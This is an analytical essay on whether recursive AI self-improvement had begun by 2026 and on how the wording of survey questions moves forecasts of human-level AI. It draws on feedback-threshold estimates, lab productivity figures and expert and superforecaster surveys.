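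In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) made a forecast rather than declaring that the takeoff had begun. He wrote on 6 September that he strongly expected that "this speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". He based this on internal results and expected AI systems to increasingly drive their own development over the next few years. The forecast would be wrong if progress stalled before that happened. A deliberate slowdown wouldn't refute it, because he made it conditional on development continuing along its current path, which he hoped it would not do.

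Pachocki also cited Kurzweil's predictions and wrote that machine intelligence was "starting to exceed that of humans in transformative ways". That claim is about how capable AI is, and it could be true whether or not progress is speeding up.

Also in September, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote a paper on an intelligence explosion with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. Hinton and Bengio are two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, so the concern extends beyond the companies. But the paper isn't independent confirmation of the companies' statements, because some of its authors work there.

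In reply to Amodei's essay, Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Neither reply added evidence about how fast AI was advancing.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", so he evidently thought the process was still partial. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he had taken a similar position in September, that self-improvement was not yet fully autonomous.

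### What counts as self-improvement

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found that people use it inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history, even hammers used to make better hammers. An Anthropic publication reserves it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Amodei's statement that RSI is "starting to happen" is trivially true under the first definition but, by his own account, not yet true under the second.

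In *Research acceleration*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) joked that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was OpenAI's "new AGI". He noticed that one of the company's two September posts on the subject didn't spell out the abbreviation. The comparison is fair, because companies also used "AGI" for years without agreeing on what would count as it.

In Der Spiegel (2026), an interviewee named Yang took a stricter view and gave two reasons why current systems don't yet improve themselves in the full sense. First, people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve, whereas a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would divide that goal into smaller tasks itself. Second, the systems aren't good enough at judging their own results, so developers have to check the code that the systems write. Yang's conditions are useful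 because each could be met on a particular date. Meeting them would show that AI can do the research alone, but not that progress would then speed up.

### When feedback sustains itself

Whether progress speeds up on its own depends on how large each gain is compared with the one that caused it. Suppose AI capability rises by one unit, and the better AI speeds up research enough to produce a further gain of g units. That gain produces another of g², and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

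1 + g + g² + g³ + ... = 1/(1 − g).

| Size of each gain compared with the last (g) | Total of the first five gains | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | No finite total |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | No finite total |

With g at 0.5, feedback doubles the original gain and then fades out. At 0.9, it multiplies the gain tenfold but still fades out. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that g is at least 1.

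Even then, the curve need not have a blow-up date. If g is 1 and each round of research takes a year, capability rises in a straight line, by one unit a year. If g is 1.1, it grows exponentially. A blow-up would also require the rounds to get shorter fast enough, as they do in Solomonoff's model.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) formalises the idea with a "reproduction number", which in epidemiology is the number of people each infected person infects. For AI, it is the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next.

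A system can therefore pass a reproduction number of 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. In the table, the totals for 0.9 and 1.1 differ only moderately after five gains, although the first has a limit of 10 and the second has none. Progress can also be very fast with a reproduction number below 1, for instance if companies keep adding computing power. So Amodei's observation that AI is advancing faster would not alone show that the feedback sustains itself, and the lack of a clear break in public data doesn't rule it out.

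### How strong the feedback is

METR's Cunningham and his co-authors tried to estimate the strength of this feedback. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that AI systems can produce with the human workforce, training compute and other outside inputs held fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Full automation of research would not guarantee either, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

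In their model, AI capability helps researchers find better algorithms. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability, which allows companies to train more capable systems. An acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. The number of staff and the supply of chips have also grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this number at 1.
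2. The response of capability to better algorithms. Across past models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 raised the score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
3. The response of research effort to capability, meaning how much one more point on the index adds to research.

The first two numbers multiply to 6.5, so the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

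No one has measured the third number directly. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the company's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point, which is a 9 percent increase.

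That is below 15 percent, so on this calculation the feedback does not sustain itself. The economists think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, which would make the true figure lower still. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. The table shows what each figure would imply over the same 16 points. The last two columns use the formula for g, with the product of the three numbers as g.

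| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | g | Final total for each unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 |

To reach 15 percent per point, the same improvement in Claude would have had to make research about nine times as productive.

The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests, partly because 9 percent is an average over more than a year. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the response has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

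The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Estimates range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a system. If the tenfold figure is right and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent estimate.

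Other corrections make an acceleration less likely. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than the rate assumed in the model, each unit of input is producing less progress, and the threshold is higher. Engineering is also only part of research, so a fourfold gain for engineers would be a smaller gain for research as a whole.

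The calculation also leaves out the feedback loop in which revenue from better AI buys more chips. Including it would make an acceleration easier to sustain, though the economists expect loops through the wider economy to be slower. The estimate seems a reasonable guide to what researchers should measure, but weak evidence about which side of the threshold AI was on in 2026.

### Spurts and narrow accelerations

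Feedback that sustains itself at one moment may not last. If AI is good at improving only some training processes, the others become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a component that already runs at 50 percent efficiency, which can at most double. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until it reaches one of these limits.

Experiments may be another bottleneck. According to one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for work other than the final training of its products. If AI researchers need as many experiments per discovery as human researchers do, adding more AI researchers won't help much without more chips.

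An acceleration could also be confined to tasks that help improve algorithms. Computers can usually check the results of these tasks, as they can for many problems in mathematics and programming. In that case Christiano's test would show nothing unusual, because the abilities that matter for most of the economy would improve no faster than before. Someone could reasonably say that a takeoff had begun inside the laboratories even though world output showed no sign of it.

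### The laboratories' own measures

Several companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Nearly all the figures come from the companies or from surveys of people who use the AI tools.

| Measure | Reported result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI code that AI writes | More than 80% | Anthropic |
| Lines of code each Anthropic engineer merges per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
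| How often Claude beats human researchers at research decisions | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain at Anthropic | About 4 times | Survey of its staff |
| Agent-workdays for each human workday at OpenAI | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for AI coding | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | METR's survey of users |

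Some of these numbers sound more impressive than they are. A share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1 percent or less, and growth that fast must soon stop because a share can't exceed 100 percent. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned that 3.1 agent-workdays may sound like three additional researchers. An AI agent that runs for a day doesn't necessarily do as much work as a researcher does in a day. Lines of code are a similarly weak measure because a longer program isn't always better.

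On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an AI system able to work as a research intern. Altman and Pachocki had said in October 2025 that OpenAI would have such a system by September 2026. Pachocki's timetable, which The Information called "very specific", also included a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI uses "automated research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI both set the target and judged whether it had met it. OpenAI's figures, reported in Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, show that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour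 tasks that agents completed successfully. People also still set the research priorities.

Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. Asking which he would choose is a sensible, if informal, way to compare the two, but his answer is one employee's opinion of his employer's product.

None of these measures by itself shows that AI research is speeding up. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a research project and AI makes it four times as fast. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of its former time, so research is about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would make research only 1.7 times as fast.

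Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI, and as of September 2026 it had not found one. In the simple sum, a doubling corresponds to a g of 0.5, so an acceleration would meet this criterion well before the feedback could sustain itself. The finding is hard to reconcile with a drastic speed-up since the summer unless the speed-up was smaller than twofold, too recent to count as sustained, or not mainly due to AI.

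Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research Claude leads, but this share can rise without research getting faster. If Claude led a quarter of all projects and each took as long as before, the index would be 25 percent.

Naam makes a similar distinction when he reads OpenAI's data on real research work, finding that ability rose but its rate of improvement did not. If the length of task that AI can finish grows by the same percentage every month, growth stays exponential, even though AI does more of the research each month and every measure of automation goes up. Altman and Amodei are right that AI now does a large part of the work of building AI. Their stronger claim, that this is making progress accelerate, needs evidence that the rate of improvement is rising.

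The companies hold much of that evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues would also like randomised trials that measure how much more research people get done with a newer model than with an older one. A series of such trials would show whether the gain per point was approaching 15 percent.

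## How the wording of a forecast question moves its date

People who disagree about whether a takeoff has begun often mean different things by "takeoff". Forecasts of human-level AI have the same problem. Surveys can measure the effect of wording by asking similar people differently worded questions at the same time. When AI Impacts did this in 2023, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date by 69 years.

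### All tasks or all occupations

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked some when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when "full automation of labor" would arrive, defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

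The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. This order is odd, because full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation.

Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents were comparable. They analysed 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. The gap between the two forecasts also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it wasn't a fluke of one round.

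Nobody knows what causes the gap, but the questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last machines could replace. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may have answered as if employers had to have actually replaced their workers, although the question ruled this out. Others may have assumed that occupations involve physical work and tasks don't.

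The occupations respondents named give little support to the idea about physical work. They most often named their own field, computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and health care (56).

The dates for single tasks contain a similar contradiction. Respondents gave AI even odds of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by 2050. That is three years later than the date for every task, which should include this one. Perhaps people asked about "every task" don't think of the hardest ones.

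The earlier date, for tasks, gets most of the attention. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, admitted that her headline forecast was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the date for tasks was still far more widely reported in the next round. He prefers to combine the two questions, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. This is a sensible way to reduce the error if both questions are about the same event, but 2073 isn't the date of either event if respondents thought the questions were about different ones.

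### A year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the questions. Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and filled in the number of years until each. The other half saw three periods, which for high-level machine intelligence were 10, 20 and 40 years, and filled in the probabilities. The 50 percent point was 17 years ahead, in 2040, with the first form and 34 years ahead, in 2057, with the second. The published date of 2047 gives both forms equal weight, and Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate.

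The raw answers, without any curve fitting, show the same effect. In Adamczewski's tabulation, respondents who were given a probability of 50 percent and asked for the number of years gave a median answer of 20 years. Those who were given 20 years and asked for the probability gave a median of 30 percent, and the median reached 50 percent only for 40 years. For all occupations, the first form produced a median of 70 years for a 50 percent probability, while the second produced a median of only 10 percent within 50 years.

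A combined date can also hide a split between respondents. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent. Suppose half the respondents are certain that machines will be able to do every job by 2060, and the rest are certain that this won't happen before 2200. The average is then 50 percent throughout the 140 years in between, and no date in that period matches anyone's forecast.

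The answers about occupations come fairly close to this. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents near 0 percent and another near 100. When he reran the original method, he got 2110 instead of 2116, and the average didn't reach 80 percent until 2843. On such a flat curve, small changes in the calculation can easily move the date by several years.

### The newer survey

AI Impacts released its next round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new dates as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the rounds as very similar in design, so it seems fair to compare them.

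In 2016 the forecast date for all tasks was 2061. Eight years of progress in AI moved that date 19 years earlier, but asking about occupations instead of tasks still moves it 56 years later.

The new dates come from answers the researchers gave in December 2024, well before publication. Only about 10 percent of those invited replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used to find invitees.

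### Lists of tests

The forecasting site Metaculus lists tests that a single AI system must pass, and avoids phrases like "every task". On 26 July 2026, its forecasters' date for the first "weakly general AI" was 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 people's forecasts. Their date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, based on about 1,900.

The weakly general system has to pass a text-based Turing test and score at least 90 percent on a test of common-sense reasoning. It must also outscore three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

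The general system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send pictures and sound and try to expose it as a machine. It must also score high on MMLU and a set of programming problems, and control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. The robot task and the harder Turing test probably account for most of the four-year gap, since language models already do well on exams and programming problems.

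Neither list requires a system to do even one whole job. But someone has to run the tests and announce the result before either question can resolve. A company has little commercial reason to check whether its best model can learn an old video game, so the 2028 date partly depends on whether anyone checks.

### Agreement that AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, and also asks superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast was an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, of 2050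 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

Dropping that condition makes the date later. If someone gives AGI an 80 percent chance before 2100, and a 50 percent chance by 2050 provided that it arrives this century, the plain chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The year with an even chance must then be after 2050. (This is only a rough guide to the panel, because the 80 percent and the 2050 are separate medians and may come from different people.)

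Asking what panelists will agree on can cause a different misunderstanding. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, FRI first reported this as a 23 percent probability, then corrected the wording after criticism that came partly from titotal. The expected share and the probability can be very different, because an expert who is sure that the panel will split 23 to 77 would give the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that everybody will pick "rapid".

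With a looser definition, some researchers think AGI has already arrived. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent said such a system exists and another 24 percent expected one within two years. The sample is too small to tell us much about the whole field. Under FRI's definition, saying that AGI exists would mean claiming that AI already beats top professionals in every desk job.

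### Narrower and easier tests

Some forecasts have early dates because they cover only one kind of work. AI Futures Project's "automated coder" would take over all the coding at a leading AI company. With Kokotajlo's settings, the group's December 2025 model predicts such a system in 2029. The system might still be unable to do most other jobs.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower standard instead. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of how well AI did text-based tasks from American occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88 to 97 percent success by 2030.

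Success here means work of "minimally sufficient quality", while high-level machine intelligence has to do every task better than people and at lower cost. The 2030 and 2042 dates could therefore both be right, even though news reports might describe either as the year when AI can do our jobs.

### Tests by consequences

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted the term to include systems that change the world but lack many human abilities.

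A test like this can only be met some time after someone builds a capable system. Businesses have to buy the system and reorganise their work around it, and regulators may have to approve it. The effects then have to grow until they are comparable to those of industrialisation.

Scott Alexander estimates this delay separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50 percent chance that it will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after that. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. His two estimates together suggest that AI will be doing half of knowledge work around 2044, although adding medians gives only an approximate date.

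Economic forecasts show the same separation. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year, far below Davidson's 30 percent.

Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave a 50 percent chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a follow-up survey they gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, even though that date is ten years later. The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI with a comparably profound effect.

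AI's effects always follow the abilities that cause them, but they can come before other milestones of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the median expert on FRI's panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That is ten years before the panel's later date for AGI. AI could also become transformative in Karnofsky's sense while people are still better at some tasks.

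| Term | What must be observed | Whose forecast | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | One system passes four tests, including a text-only Turing test and a video game | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | Someone runs the tests and announces the result |
| Automated coder | AI can do all the coding at an AI company | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 2029 | Kokotajlo's settings |
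| First general AI system | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | Someone runs the tests and announces the result |
| AGI, as ability to do jobs | AI is intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Scott Alexander | 2034 | None; AI needn't be doing the jobs |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 | No major disruption to science |
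| AGI, as agreed by a panel | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Full automation of labor | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 | None stated |
| AGI, as substitution or effect | Cheap AI can replace all human labour, or has a comparably profound effect | XPT superforecasters | 13% chance by 2070 | Either part of the definition is enough |

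### Disagreement that wording can't explain

Some forecasters disagree about the future even when the question is carefully worded. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely machines were to outperform people at every task within 20 years, the median answer was 30 percent. But 15 percent of respondents put the chance at 4 percent or less, and another 15 percent put it at 75 percent or more. Respondents seem to underestimate this spread, since only 10 percent of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about the date.

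People can still interpret "every task" differently, so wording may also explain part of that spread. Forecasts about solving a famous mathematical problem leave less room for interpretation, but they also vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which one-quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 percent.

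Forecasts of METR's time horizon have a fixed unit and success rate, so they should be the easiest to compare. FRI asked when AI would reach 80 percent success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' was 2028 and the public's was 2037. These groups answered the same question, so the nine-year gap between the superforecasters and the public looks like a real difference of opinion about pace.

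The experts' answers are not very consistent with each other. They expected the longest 80 percent horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, and if that took until 2030, each doubling would take between two and a half and just over three years. At METR's slowest measured pace, a doubling every 196.5 days, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would reach eight hours in August 2027.

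Perhaps the experts expected a sharp slowdown after 2026. They may also have answered differently because one question asked what level would be reached by a given date and the other asked when a given level would be reached, much like the two forms in the AI Impacts survey. Anyone who wants to know how fast a group expects AI to improve should probably ask both kinds of question.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the results of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so near-term results haven't settled the argument about later dates. Forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what will follow.

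Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers generally expected AI to get better at coding and mathematics and eventually to develop AI itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't resolve this, because the dispute is over how strongly AI research speeds itself up.

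### What the title of AI 2027 meant

Even when forecasters use the same definition, the date they quote can be a median, a most likely year or a step in a scenario. When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was roughly its authors' single most likely year for superhuman AI, by their own account, and their medians were later. Many readers took the title to mean that they expected it that year. Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, and according to Epoch AI, his median for AGI was at one point around 2031.

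The most likely year for an event can come well before the median year, because the event can't happen in the past but could happen very late. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2 percent chance to 2025, 8 percent to 2026, 15 percent to 2027, 13 percent to 2028, 11 percent to 2029 and 9 percent to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in early 2030. The forecaster gives a 75 percent chance that the event won't have happened by the end of 2027.

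In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives AGI almost exactly that probability, a 25 percent chance by 2027. His median is 2034, the year by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not. A reader who mistook 2027 for his median might think he had pushed his forecast back by seven years.

A scenario is also a chain of conditional forecasts. AI 2027 has superintelligence following automated coding within months, which is a claim about how long takeoff lasts once such coding systems exist. If they arrived in 2031 and superintelligence followed nine months later, the scenario's starting date would be four years off but its interval would be about right. If they don't exist by the end of 2027, that will be evidence about the starting date but won't directly test the interval.
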